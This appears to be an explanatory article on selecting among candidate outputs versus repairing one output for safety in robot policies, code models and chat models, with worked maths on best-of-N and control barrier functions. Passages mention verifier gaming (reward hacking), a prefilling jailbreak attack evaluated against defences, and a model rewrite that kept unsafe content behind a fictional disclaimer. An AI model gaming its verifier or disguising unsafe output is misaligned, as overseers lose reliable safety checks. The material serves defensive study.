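# Selecting Among Candidate Outputs or Repairing One Output for Safety

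## What it means to select an output or to repair one

People who run AI systems often add a safety step between generating an output and using it. This step is usually selection or repair. In selection, the system generates several outputs and a checking program chooses among them. Repair changes a single output until it counts as safe. Roboticists, programmers who work with code-writing models, and operators of chat services use both methods, mostly under different names.

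### Three unsafe drafts

In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) had a real robot arm put red blocks into a box while a person beside it took the green ones. The robot's policy is a model that turns camera images into short sequences of movements called action chunks. Suppose the next chunk would drive the gripper into the person's hand. In selection, the robot samples more chunks from the policy, say eight, and executes the one that scores best. *DiVeR* (2026) describes this arrangement for vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take an instruction in words along with the images. Repair alters the original chunk, either by bending the motion just enough to clear the hand or by slowing the arm along its planned path.

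In the second case, a code model has written a function that looks up a bank balance by customer name. The function pastes whatever the customer typed into the text of a database command, so anyone who types SQL, the language of such commands, instead of a name can make the database run it. This flaw is called SQL injection and is listed as *CWE-89* in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses. The usual fix is a parameterized query. In the Java example in GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022), the command has a question mark as a placeholder for the name, and a separate line supplies the name, so the database treats the name as data. Selection would generate several versions of the function and keep one that passes a static analyzer, a program that inspects code without running it. Repair would give a model the flawed version and the analyzer's warning, and the model would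 put in the question mark. Some repairs need a larger edit because, as GitHub notes, placeholders do not work for every part of a query.

The third draft is a chat answer about storing household cleaners, sound except for one paragraph that explains in usable detail how to make a poisonous gas. In *Generative AI Security*, Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2024) describe the selection remedy, which runs the model ten times on the same prompt, has a second model score how well each answer obeys the rules, and keeps the best. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) study a repair remedy that sends a flagged answer to a rewriting model, puts the new text through the same filter once, and blocks the reply if the filter flags it again. Rewrites vary widely in what they change. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), GPT-4o edited unsafe replies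 into safe ones. Some edits removed dangerous items or made drug instructions vaguer, while one left the content alone and added a note calling the scenario fictional.

### Terms

A *generator* is the model that produces the outputs, here the robot policy, the code model or the chat model. A *candidate* is one complete output from the generator, before selection or repair. A *verifier* is anything that judges an output. It may be a simulator, a test suite, a static analyzer, or a learned model such as a safety classifier or a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer.

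The verifier's verdict and the truth can come apart. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) give a compact notation for this in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. For a prompt $x$, let $g^\star(x,y)=1$ when the output $y$ is truly safe, and let $\hat g(x,y)$ be a score between 0 and 1 from a learned safety model. Then

- the true safe set is $\{y : g^\star(x,y)=1\}$;
- the accepted safe set is $\{y : \hat g(x,y)\ge b\}$, for a threshold $b$ that the operator picks.

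A *false acceptance* is an output in the accepted set but outside the true set, such as the gas recipe worded so blandly that the classifier passes it. The opposite error, rejecting a safe output, makes the system less useful. Raising $b$ shrinks the accepted set, which can only reduce false acceptances and increase rejections of safe outputs.

In control engineering, a verifier can sometimes guarantee that every action it accepts is safe, though it also rejects some safe actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys such methods. The verifier computes every state the machine could reach after an action, with margins for error, and accepts the action only if all those states are safe and leave a safe way to continue. The guarantee requires a model of the machine and its surroundings that covers everything relevant to safety, and no comparable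 model exists for the meaning of a paragraph.

*Coherence* is whether the final output still works as a whole. For example, the block lands in the box, the function returns the right balance, or the answer is consistent and still addresses the question. Robotics papers often combine coherence with safety in one number. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a safe-success rate, the share of runs in which the robot finished the task and hit no obstacle.

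*Residual risk* is the probability that an output released by the whole procedure is unsafe. It depends on the error rates of both the generator and the verifier. Hu and colleagues measure a similar quantity, the share of shown replies that are harmful, but they prefer to divide by all conversations, including blocked ones. An operator can lower the harmful share of shown replies just by blocking more.

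### The procedures, step by step

Rejection sampling is the plainest form of selection.

1. Draw one candidate from the generator.
2. Run the verifier on it.
3. Return the candidate if it passes. Otherwise discard it and draw again, up to a set limit.

When a system draws candidates until one passes a check, the output follows the generator's distribution, restricted to the accepted set and rescaled. If a fraction $q$ of candidates pass and there is no limit on the number of draws, this takes $1/q$ draws on average, or five when one candidate in five passes.

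Best-of-N selection replaces the pass mark with a contest.

1. Draw $N$ candidates independently.
2. Score each one with the verifier.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score.

Zhu and colleagues use "rejection sampling" and "best-of-N" as synonyms, but the procedures fail differently. Rejection sampling can end with nothing to return, whereas best-of-N always returns the top-ranked candidate, even when all $N$ are dangerous.

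Filter-then-rank selection, which Wachi and colleagues call constrained best-of-N, judges safety and quality separately.

1. Draw $N$ candidates.
2. Discard those that fail the safety check.
3. Return the survivor with the highest quality score.
4. If there is no survivor, abstain or use a fallback.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern for code and reasoning problems. The filter is an automatic check, and the designer declares a fallback in advance.

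Projection is repair for outputs made of numbers, such as the speeds of a robot's joints.

1. Take the single action $a$ that the policy proposes.
2. If the verifier accepts it in the current state $s$, execute it unchanged.
3. Otherwise execute the closest accepted action,
$$\tilde a=\arg\min_{\hat a}\ \mathrm{dist}(a,\hat a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \varphi(s,\hat a)=1,$$
where $\varphi$ equals 1 for the actions that the verifier accepts.
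4. If no accepted action exists, use the fallback.

For example, a gripper might be moving towards a hand at 0.5 metres per second and sideways at 0.1, with a limit of 0.2 on its speed of approach as the only constraint. Under ordinary straight-line distance, projection reduces the speed towards the hand to 0.2 and leaves the harmless sideways speed at 0.1. Real systems derive such limits from the robot's position and dynamics, often using control barrier functions, which turn a rule about safe states into a rule about commands.

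A safety filter is a component that checks every proposed action and changes or overrides the unsafe ones. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language-model agents and divide the filter into a monitor that evaluates the action, a fallback policy, and an intervention scheme that determines what runs.

Projection requires a measure of distance between actions, and Krasowski and colleagues warn that there may be no way to define one for discrete actions. The problem is serious for text. Deleting "not" from a warning, for example, changes only a few characters but reverses the advice. Systems therefore repair text and code by rewriting them instead.

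1. Run a critic on the draft and collect its feedback: an error report, a failed test, a critique in words.
2. Give the draft and the feedback to a refining model, which writes a new version.
3. Run the verifier on the new version.
4. Return it if it passes. Otherwise revise again, up to a set limit, or use the fallback.

The critic, the refining model and the generator may be the same model with different instructions. Hu and colleagues say that a second pass through the filter in step 3 ensures "consistency with the deployed filter, not ground-truth safety".

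Every one of these procedures except plain best-of-N can come up empty, and then the system needs a fallback.

1. Before acting, prepare an action or reply that is acceptable without the generator's help.
2. Use it when no candidate survives, the projection has no solution, or the revisions run out.
3. Go back to the generator once it proposes something acceptable.

The filter of Römer and colleagues checks a stretch of a robot's intended motion together with a complete stop appended to it. If the check fails, the robot carries out the last stop that passed. In chat, the fallback is normally a refusal. But doing nothing can itself be dangerous, as in Pandya and colleagues' example of an agent that refuses to steer a car already speeding toward an obstacle. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proves that any fallback will do if the monitor accurately predicts whether it would keep the system safe, because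 the filter can then step in while the fallback would still work.

### Repairing an output and repairing the model

In this literature, "repair" can mean revising an output or changing the model that produced it. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, a survey by Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), defines the refining model as a function from the input $x$, the draft $\hat y$ and the feedback $c$ to a revised output $y_{new}$. It also describes systems that use the feedback to repair the language model itself, through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. This changes the model's weights and so affects every later output, whereas revising one answer leaves the model just as likely to make the same mistake again.

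*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) contrasts fine-tuning a robot's policy on collision-free demonstrations with filtering the policy's output. Fine-tuning works only as far as the demonstrations represent the hazard, so the engineer has to anticipate it. The filter can protect an object named at the time of use. Output repair and selection both leave the generator fixed, so they also suit people who have no access to the weights.

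Correcting outputs is harder to distinguish from changing the model when the corrected outputs become training data. In self-training, a critic filters the model's own outputs and the model then learns from those that remain. Krasowski and colleagues also describe reinforcement learning in which the policy trains on the corrected action or receives a penalty whenever the filter intervenes. Both methods still change the model, even though the training signal comes from filtering or correcting its outputs.

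### Constraining an output while it is unfinished

Both approaches, as described so far, act on a complete draft, but a system can also intervene while the draft is being written. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), the model generates several possible continuations, or blocks, each a few words long. A scorer trained on unfinished text picks one, and the process repeats from there. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this procedure is the same as best-of-N when the block is as long as the entire answer.

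Other constrained generation methods are closer to repair. A diffusion policy produces a movement by refining random noise over many small steps, and Römer and colleagues cite work that projects the partly formed movement onto a safe set during those steps. The policy's later steps can then build on the corrected version, which is impossible when a filter is applied only at the end. Constrained generation therefore falls between selection and repair, closer to selection if it chooses among the generator's continuations and closer to repair if it overwrites them. Classifications differ, however. Pan and colleagues count reranking candidates as correction during generation, while Hariri and colleagues distinguish choosing among finished candidates from searching over unfinished ones.

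### What selection cannot return

If the generator produces a safe output with probability $p$, then $N$ independent draws contain at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. With ten draws, that probability is 65 per cent when $p=0.1$ and 1 per cent when $p=0.001$. When $p=0$, it is zero for any $N$, and even a perfect verifier does not help, since it can only recognise a safe candidate if the generator has produced one. Römer and colleagues observe that the large collections of demonstrations from which robot policies learn contain no evasive safety manoeuvres of the kind a filter makes, so a policy may generate few safe candidates, if any, when a hand appears in the robot's path.

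Repair does not have this limit. Projection can return a movement the policy would never have proposed, and a programmer's template can supply a safe query that the code model keeps failing to write. For language models, "never" is usually too strong, because sampling usually leaves a minute probability for almost any text. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) makes a similar point about policies that turn noise into movement. Each movement such a policy can produce comes from some starting noise, but random sampling may practically never draw that noise. When the same model rewrites its output, it has the flawed draft and the critique in front of it, so a version that was one in a million from the bare prompt may become likely.

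Selection is also limited because it must accept or reject each candidate whole, as *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) notes, even though a candidate may be partly right and partly wrong. It cannot join the good opening of one answer to the harmless ending of another.

The dispute is over whether repair's wider reach is worth having. An untouched candidate is as coherent as the generator made it, while an edit may avoid the hand but drop the block. Selection requires $N$ full drafts, projection requires a calculation at every control step, and rewriting requires rounds of critique. Both selection and repair can also lead to gaming of the verifier, or reward hacking. Picking the top score out of many candidates and revising one draft until it passes are both searches against the verifier, and either can find outputs that the verifier wrongly scores well instead of better outputs. Residual risk is the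 hardest of these matters to settle, because the operator sees which outputs passed but not which of them should have failed.

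## The case for choosing among several candidates

Supporters of selection point out that a model may produce a dangerous draft on one attempt and a safe one on the next, simply because its sampling is random. If safe drafts turn up often enough, the operator only needs a way to recognise them, and recognising a good output is usually easier than producing one. The system then returns one of the generator's own drafts unedited, and nobody needs access to the model's weights.

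Some of these premises are better supported than others. Most of the evidence for them comes from experiments on getting tasks right, and less from experiments on safety.

### Safe outputs are often already there

If each draw for a given prompt is safe with probability $p$, then $N$ independent draws contain at least one safe candidate with probability $1-(1-p)^N$.

An operator who keeps drawing until a safe candidate appears stops at draw $k$ with probability $(1-p)^{k-1}p$. The average number of draws is therefore

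$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\,(1-p)^{k-1}p=\frac{1}{p}.$$

When each draw has probability $p=0.5$ of being safe, finding a safe candidate takes two draws on average, and seven draws include one 99 per cent of the time. When $p=0.01$, the average is 100 draws, and 37 per cent of runs still have no safe candidate after that many. Sixteen draws succeed only 15 per cent of the time, and reaching 99 per cent takes 459.

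The value of $p$ has to be measured. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one of a model's samples solves. On a set of software issues from GitHub, a code model of the time solved 15.9 per cent with one attempt each and 56 per cent with 250. On a set of competitive programming problems, the coverage of a much weaker model, Gemma-2B, rose from 0.02 per cent with one attempt to 7.1 per cent with 10,000. The models could already write correct programs for the additional problems, but a single attempt usually failed.

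The same figures also show that extra attempts help little when $p$ is close to zero. If every GitHub issue had had the same 15.9 per cent chance of being solved on each attempt, ten attempts would have covered 82 per cent of them and 250 would have covered practically all. Coverage stopped at 56 per cent because $p$ differs from issue to issue and is close to zero for many. An operator who knows only the average safety rate therefore can't tell how much extra draws will help. If the average is 0.5, every prompt might have $p=0.5$, and 16 draws would almost always be enough. But extra draws would achieve nothing if half the prompts always get safe answers and the other half never do.

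### Judging is easier than producing

For some outputs this premise is true. A proof checker can confirm a proof it could not have found, and a test suite runs in seconds on a program that took much longer to write. Judging can also be fast for robots. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, timed their selection system, CoVer-VLA, on one graphics card. Generating 16 candidate movements took 445 milliseconds, and scoring them took another 8 milliseconds.

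A judge that is easy to run can still be inaccurate, though. Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a set of mathematics problems and raised the number of samples per problem from 100 to 10,000. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9 to 98.44 per cent. To select an answer, they used a reward model and majority voting, which takes the most common answer. The share of problems solved rose far less, from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent with the method that improved most.

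*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that more candidates improve the final answer only if they are diverse and the selector is reliable. The selector is often reliable for code with good tests. That is much more doubtful when the task is to judge a paragraph's safety, because the verifier is a learned model and a larger $N$ gives its errors more chances to affect which candidate is selected.

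### The result is the generator's own work

Selection leaves the chosen draft alone. If the generator writes programs that run and paragraphs that follow from one another, the returned output will usually have those virtues too, since no later step has cut into it. For rejection sampling, the claim can be made exact. Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability that the generator produces output $y$, and suppose the verifier is perfect. The system then returns $y$ with probability

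$$\pi_{\text{safe}}(y)=\begin{cases}\pi(y)/p & \text{if } y \text{ is safe}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Filtering makes every safe output more likely by the same factor, $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability that the generator's output is safe. If the generator gives one safe answer twice as often as another, the filtered system does the same. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) builds on this property. Masking forbidden words at each step of writing does not preserve it for whole texts.

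The usual measure of how far a procedure has moved away from the generator is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(q\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}\right],$$

where $q$ is the distribution of the outputs that the procedure returns. It is the average logarithm of the factor by which an output's probability has changed. For perfect rejection sampling that factor is always $1/p$, so the divergence is $-\log p$. In natural logarithms this is 0.69 at $p=0.5$ and 4.61 at $p=0.01$.

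Best-of-N selection has a limit that does not depend on $p$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that

$$D(\pi^{(N)}\,\|\,\pi)\le \log N-\frac{N-1}{N},$$

where $\pi^{(N)}$ is the distribution of the winning candidate. The expression comes from thinking about ranks. Give each candidate a number $u$ between 0 and 1 for where its score falls among everything the generator might produce. For a single draw, $u$ is uniform. The highest of $N$ draws has density $Nu^{N-1}$, and the average logarithm of that density is $\log N+(N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. Since $\mathbb{E}[\log u]=-1/N$ for the highest draw, the formula follows. For $N=16$ it gives $2.773-0.938=1.835$.

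Earlier papers treated the formula as an equality. It is nearly exact when the generator rarely produces the same output twice, but it can be far too high otherwise. In one of Beirami and colleagues' examples, a generator has only two outputs, each with probability one half, so the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, however many draws the operator makes.

Beirami and colleagues take a small divergence as a sign that the generator has largely kept its abilities. A cruder guarantee, perhaps easier to picture, is that best-of-N can make no output more than $N$ times as likely as it is in a single draw, because it returns only outputs that are among the $N$ draws. An odd answer that the generator gives once in a million attempts comes out of best-of-16 at most 16 times in a million.

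Neither guarantee depends on the verifier being right. Best-of-16 would satisfy the same bound even with a verifier that preferred poison recipes. The mathematics therefore supports the claim about coherence, but safety still depends on how well the verifier judges.

### Nothing needs retraining

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that best-of-N is easy to set up, needs no further training and works with nearly every model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, add that retraining is expensive and that an operator may have to repeat it for each new application or change in safety requirements. With selection, an operator whose requirements change may only need to adjust how the system scores candidates.

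Scoring has a difficulty of its own when one model rates helpfulness and another rates harm, because something has to set the exchange rate between them. Operators often choose it by hand. Chittepu and colleagues derive it from a harm budget instead. Let $r(x,y)$ be the helpfulness score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $c(x,y)$ its harm score. They look for the distribution $q$ that solves

$$\max_q\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D(q\,\|\,\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le\tau .$$

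Here $\tau$ is the highest average harm that the operator will tolerate, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the generator. A Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for turning a constraint into a price, replaces the budget with a single number $\lambda\ge 0$. Best-of-N then ranks the candidates by

$$r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y).$$

Suppose one answer scores 3 for helpfulness and 2 for harm, while a more cautious answer scores 2 and 0. If the total is helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times harm, the totals are $3-2\lambda$ and $2$, so the cautious answer scores higher when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5.

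To choose the harm penalty $\lambda$, Chittepu and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts and scored them all. Raising $\lambda$ can never raise the average harm of the optimal distribution, so they could use a binary search. Each step tests a value, checks whether the estimated harm is within budget, and discards the half of the range that cannot contain the answer. For the model Llama-3.2-3B and a budget of −4 (lower harm scores are safer, and they can be negative), the search settled on about 0.6. In tests of best-of-N, smaller values exceeded the budget, while larger values met it but reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

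The budget applies to the average answer, which is a real weakness for safety. Enough helpfulness can offset an answer's harm, and the average can stay within budget even if a few answers are terrible. Filter-then-rank selection is stricter because it rejects any candidate that fails the safety check, however high its helpfulness score.

When separate reward and cost models graded the answers, best-of-N with the calibrated $\lambda$ balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best among the methods that left the model's weights unchanged. Safe-RLHF, which is less convenient because it fine-tunes the model under a similar harm budget, did better still. When GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, changing $\lambda$ made hardly any difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the grader, whose ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness mostly rose and fell together. That explanation is plausible,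 but the size of the measured safety gain still depends on the grader.

### Robots that choose before they move

CoVer-VLA addresses a robot's failure to follow its instruction. Kwok and colleagues give the example of a robot that should put a plastic container in a drawer but puts it in the oven, where it could melt or catch fire. The robot chooses the wrong destination, though it may grasp and move the container competently.

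Before the robot starts, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, rewrites the instruction in several ways. The policy then proposes several action chunks for each wording. The main experiments used eight wordings and five chunks per wording, for 40 candidates at every decision. The verifier scores every candidate against the original instruction, and the robot executes the best chunk from the wording with the highest average score.

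Training such a verifier is difficult because robot datasets contain only successful demonstrations. Kwok and colleagues work around this by showing the verifier many scenes, instructions and movements in one batch and training it to match each movement to its own scene and instruction. The other movements in the batch serve as the wrong answers.

On SIMPLER, a set of simulated handling tasks, the policy alone succeeded 41.5 per cent of the time on familiar tasks and 29.7 per cent on new ones with distracting objects. Fine-tuning the policy on reworded instructions raised success on familiar tasks only to 44 per cent. Adding the verifier to the original policy raised success by 16 points on familiar tasks and 31 on new ones, and combining it with the fine-tuned policy gave 65.5 and 62.0 per cent. Using one random rewording without the verifier made little difference, with success at 42.3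 per cent on familiar tasks and 28.7 on new ones. On two real-robot tasks, the system raised success by 30 and 60 points. On PolaRiS, a harder benchmark, it raised average success from 3.8 to 13.1 per cent, a large relative gain, but the robot still failed on most attempts.

Zhang and Shah's *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* describes a second system, VERITAS, which selects actions geometrically. A vision-language model views the scene once, at the start, and draws the path that the gripper should follow on the camera image. At each decision, the policy samples five action chunks, and the verifier projects them onto the image and picks the one closest to the drawn path. This takes less than a millisecond.

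Zhang and Shah ran 50 trials of each of four tasks on a real robot arm, with two different policies. The selected movements did better every time:

| Task | Policy alone | With VERITAS |
|---|---|---|
| Carrot onto plate | 34% | 58% |
| Tape into wooden box | 42% | 58% |
| Mouse into bowl | 36% | 56% |
| Marker into mug | 34% | 60% |

The experiments also included PIVOT, in which a vision-language model chooses among simple ready-made movements without a trained policy. It never succeeded. This supports the case for selection because it suggests that much of the skill comes from the generator and that the chooser needs competent movements to choose from. In simulation, the benefit of adding candidates levelled off after about eight.

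Both systems show that selection can make a robot more competent, and the oven example shows that some incompetence is dangerous. But neither system shows that selection keeps a robot from hitting people. In VERITAS, the path stays fixed for the whole task, so a hand that enters the scene halfway through doesn't affect the score. Zhang and Shah expect problems in scenes that change quickly.

### Programs ranked by security

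Code offers a more direct test, since the verifier can look for security flaws themselves. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026), in *SecCodePRM*, trained a process reward model, which scores an output step by step as well as at the end. A step here is roughly a block of code between blank lines. The training data pair vulnerable programs with their patched versions, so the model learns which blocks had to change. For block $i$, the score $r_i$ is the model's probability that the block is secure minus its probability that the block is vulnerable. The score for the whole program is

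$$R=\sum_i w_i r_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is a constant that sets how strongly the worst blocks dominate. An ordinary average would let one injection flaw disappear among fifty harmless blocks. This weighting makes the flaw count for more.

Yu and colleagues used these scores to rank 10 or 20 candidate programs. On CWEval, a benchmark that tests programs for both function and security, the top-ranked program worked about 11 percentage points more often than the baseline's, and was both working and secure about 13 points more often. On a benchmark of general programming problems, the program with the best security score was also correct slightly more often than the one the generator rated most probable (55.19 per cent against 53.23 with the larger of two generators).

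The advantage is mostly in the first choice. On SVEN, another security benchmark, a general-purpose process reward model matched the verifier when the top three programs were considered and did slightly better with the top five. This matters little when the system returns only one program. A more serious concern is that SVEN relies on CodeQL, a static analyzer, to judge programs, and Yu and colleagues also name CodeQL as a source of training labels. A flaw that CodeQL misses might therefore pass both the verifier and the benchmark.

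### Language models under attack

In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested selection for chat models against an attack in which the attacker writes the opening words of a compliant answer and the model continues from there. Llama 3 8B generated the candidates, and a much smaller model, Llama Guard 3 1B, scored their safety.

They expected search methods that work well on reasoning problems to do well here too. Beam search keeps several unfinished answers, tries different continuations of each and drops the ones with low scores. Monte Carlo tree search explores branching continuations and looks ahead before committing to one. Both lost to plain best-of-N. With the same amount of computing for every defence, the attack succeeded on two sets of harmful prompts at these rates:

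| Defence | HEx-PHI | Ai2 Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 66.0% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 79.4% | 43.5% |
| Beam search | 75.8% | 41.5% |
| Best-of-N | 58.2% | 28.5% |
| Saffron-1 | 40.9% | 17.5% |

The elaborate methods used their compute on judging. Tree search has to call the safety model ten times to compare ten possible next tokens (the words or word fragments that make up a model's text), and it repeats this at every step. Best-of-N calls the safety model once per finished answer, which leaves more compute for generating answers. On reasoning problems, a search can also check a final answer by seeing whether many attempts agree on it, but this doesn't work for harmful requests because they have no single right safe reply.

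Saffron-1 keeps the tree search but reduces the computation needed for judging. Its safety model predicts a score for every possible next token in a single call, so comparing ten continuations takes no more compute than scoring one. The search considers only tokens to which the generator gives a reasonably high probability, which helps keep the text fluent. It also excludes tokens that never appeared in the safety model's training data, because their scores are meaningless.

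This is good evidence for simple selection over the usual alternatives, and for steering an unfinished answer once the judge takes little enough compute to run. It is weaker evidence that selection makes a model safe, since four in ten HEx-PHI attacks still succeeded against the best method at this budget. A wider search with 64 partial answers lowered that rate only to about one in three.

### When every candidate is unsafe

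The obvious objection to selection is that it can only abstain when every candidate is unsafe. Zhang and Shah acknowledge this limit in their own system, whose verifier can only pick among the movements that the policy generates.

Drawing more candidates does not always help. Brown and colleagues tested eight Pythia models on competitive programming problems, and none produced a correct program in 10,000 attempts per problem. Better scoring does not always help either. Chittepu and colleagues tightened the limit on harm for Llama-3.2-3B, and the penalty needed to meet it rose from 0.6 at a limit of −4 to 1.7 at −4.25 and 17.4 at −4.5. At −5, no penalty was enough. A higher penalty changes the ranking of the candidates, but by then the model was producing hardly any that were harmless enough to rank first.

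Supporters have two reasonable replies. First, an operator can often get a wider range of candidates without changing the model's weights. Kwok and colleagues compared ways of generating candidates by measuring how close the best one came to a known correct movement. Rewording the instruction worked better than sampling repeatedly from a single wording, and combining the two worked better than either alone. A prompt with $p$ near zero under one wording may have an ordinary $p$ under another.

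The other reply is that abstaining is often the right result. A chat model that finds no acceptable answer to a request for a poison recipe should refuse, and a code assistant can report that it found no secure code. Repeated rejection is also informative. If 16 independent draws all fail an accurate check, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that $p$ is below about 0.17, and can stop sampling.

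That defence works only when there is time to wait. If a coding assistant returns nothing, the programmer loses a few minutes. But a robot arm already moving towards someone's hand must act within a fraction of a second, and if none of its sampled movements avoids the hand, the safe movement has to come from somewhere other than the policy.

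## The case for correcting an action: safety filters for robots and agents

A safety filter can supply that movement because it calculates one instead of waiting for the policy to propose it. The filter needs only one proposal, so the robot spends no time sampling others, and the correction is quick to compute. The filter that Römer and colleagues built for robot arms runs a thousand times a second. The most ambitious claim for filters is that, given a correct model of the machine and its surroundings, an engineer can prove that the filtered machine never leaves the safe set. A selection system could match that proof only by keeping a verified fallback for when no candidate passes, and it would then depend on a safety filter too.

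### The closest safe command

Control engineers describe a machine by its state $x$, which lists quantities such as positions and speeds, and by the command $u$ that its motors receive. For many machines the state changes according to

$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)\,u,$$

where the dot means rate of change, $f$ is the motion that happens without any command, and $g$ describes how the command acts. The engineer then chooses a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside.

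Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the underlying idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. The state stays in the safe set exactly when $\dot h\ge 0$ at every point of the edge, so that $h$ is never falling when it reaches zero. A rule that applies only at the edge gives a controller no warning. Requiring $\dot h\ge 0$ everywhere would be far too strict, because a robot could then never move closer to a wall. A control barrier function is a compromise in which $h$ may fall, but ever more slowly as it nears zero:

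$$\dot h\ \ge\ -\gamma h .$$

The constant $\gamma>0$ sets how boldly the machine may approach the edge. (The general definition replaces $\gamma h$ with any strictly increasing function of $h$ that is zero at zero.) Multiplying by $e^{\gamma t}$ shows why the condition is enough:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{\gamma t}h\right)=e^{\gamma t}\left(\dot h+\gamma h\right)\ge 0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad h(t)\ \ge\ h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}.$$

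If $h$ starts positive, it stays positive.

Since $\dot h=\nabla h\cdot(f+gu)$, the condition is linear in the command. If the policy proposes $u_0$, closest-point projection solves

$$u^*=\arg\min_{u}\ \tfrac12\|u-u_0\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ \ge\ -\gamma h(x).$$

This is a quadratic program, a kind of problem that standard software solves quickly. With a single constraint and no limit on the size of the command, there is even a formula. Write the constraint as $c\cdot u\ge d$. Then

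$$u^*=u_0+\frac{\max(0,\ d-c\cdot u_0)}{\|c\|^2}\,c .$$

A safe proposal makes the maximum zero and goes through unchanged. An unsafe one moves just far enough to meet the constraint.

Suppose a cart on a rail is at $x=0.8$ metres, with a wall at $x=1$, and the command $u$ sets its velocity, so $\dot x=u$. Let $h=1-x$ be the distance to the wall, and let $\gamma=2$. Then $\dot h=-u$, and the condition becomes $u\le 2h$. The policy proposes $u=1.0$ metre per second, which would hit the wall in a fifth of a second. Since $h=0.2$, the limit is 0.4, and the filter changes the command to $u=0.4$, the closest allowed value. At $x=0.9$ the limit drops to 0.2. If the policy keeps proposing 1.0, the gap shrinks from 20 centimetres to 2.7 in one second, and the cart keeps approaching the wall without reaching it. At $x=0.3$ the limit is 1.4, so the filter leaves the proposed 1.0 unchanged.

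The same rule also corrects small errors. If the boundary is a line on the floor and a disturbance pushes the cart to $x=1.05$, then $h=-0.05$ and the condition requires $u\le-0.1$, which sends the cart back. Ames and colleagues also prove the converse result that if any controller can keep the machine inside a closed and bounded safe set with a smooth enough edge, then $h$ satisfies a condition of this type. The method therefore doesn't exclude any such set.

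The closest safe command may not be the best one. Krasowski and colleagues compared correction methods on a simulated quadrotor while it was learning to hover. All the methods prevented every violation, but replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one earned more reward on average than projection, which picks the closest safe action. They also cite an argument by Fisac and others that, in uncertain surroundings, moving as far as possible from danger works better than making the smallest change. Projection puts every corrected command on the edge of the allowed set, where an error in the model matters most. The quadrotor result comes from training, so it is weaker evidence about filtering a finished policy.

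### A safe set that the machine can stay inside

The cart in the example obeys a velocity command instantly, but real machines have momentum. Suppose instead that the command is an acceleration and that the brakes can slow the cart by at most 1 metre per second every second. At $x=0.8$ and a speed of 1.0 metre per second, the cart needs 0.5 metres to stop but has only 0.2. Its position is still safe, but no command can prevent the crash. With the earlier choice $h=1-x$, the filter can't enforce the constraint by changing the command, because the rate of change of $h$ is minus the speed, and the acceleration does not appear in it.

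The filter therefore needs a smaller safe set, one that contains only states from which the machine can stay safe indefinitely. Ames and colleagues give a general way to build it. The engineer chooses an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve, works out the path that the machine would follow, and defines $h$ as the smallest safety margin anywhere along that path. For a cart moving at speed $v\ge 0$ towards the wall, with maximum braking $a$, this gives

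$$h(x,v)=1-x-\frac{v^2}{2a},$$

the distance left over after an emergency stop. With $a=1$ and $x=0.8$, a speed of 0.6 gives $h=0.02$, while a speed of 1.0 gives $h=-0.3$. Under full braking the cart uses up distance exactly as fast as its stopping distance shrinks, so $h$ stays constant. Wherever $h\ge 0$, then, at least one available command meets the barrier condition, and the projection always has a solution.

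Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, review filters that rely on such a manoeuvre, which they call a backup policy. They define the recoverable set as the states from which the backup policy avoids every violation and ends, within a fixed time, in a region where it can remain. Filters can use this set in different ways:

- Backup control barrier functions project the proposed command onto those that keep the machine in the recoverable set.
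- Model predictive shielding simulates one control step of the original policy followed by the backup. If the whole path is safe, the machine takes the step, and otherwise it starts the backup at once.
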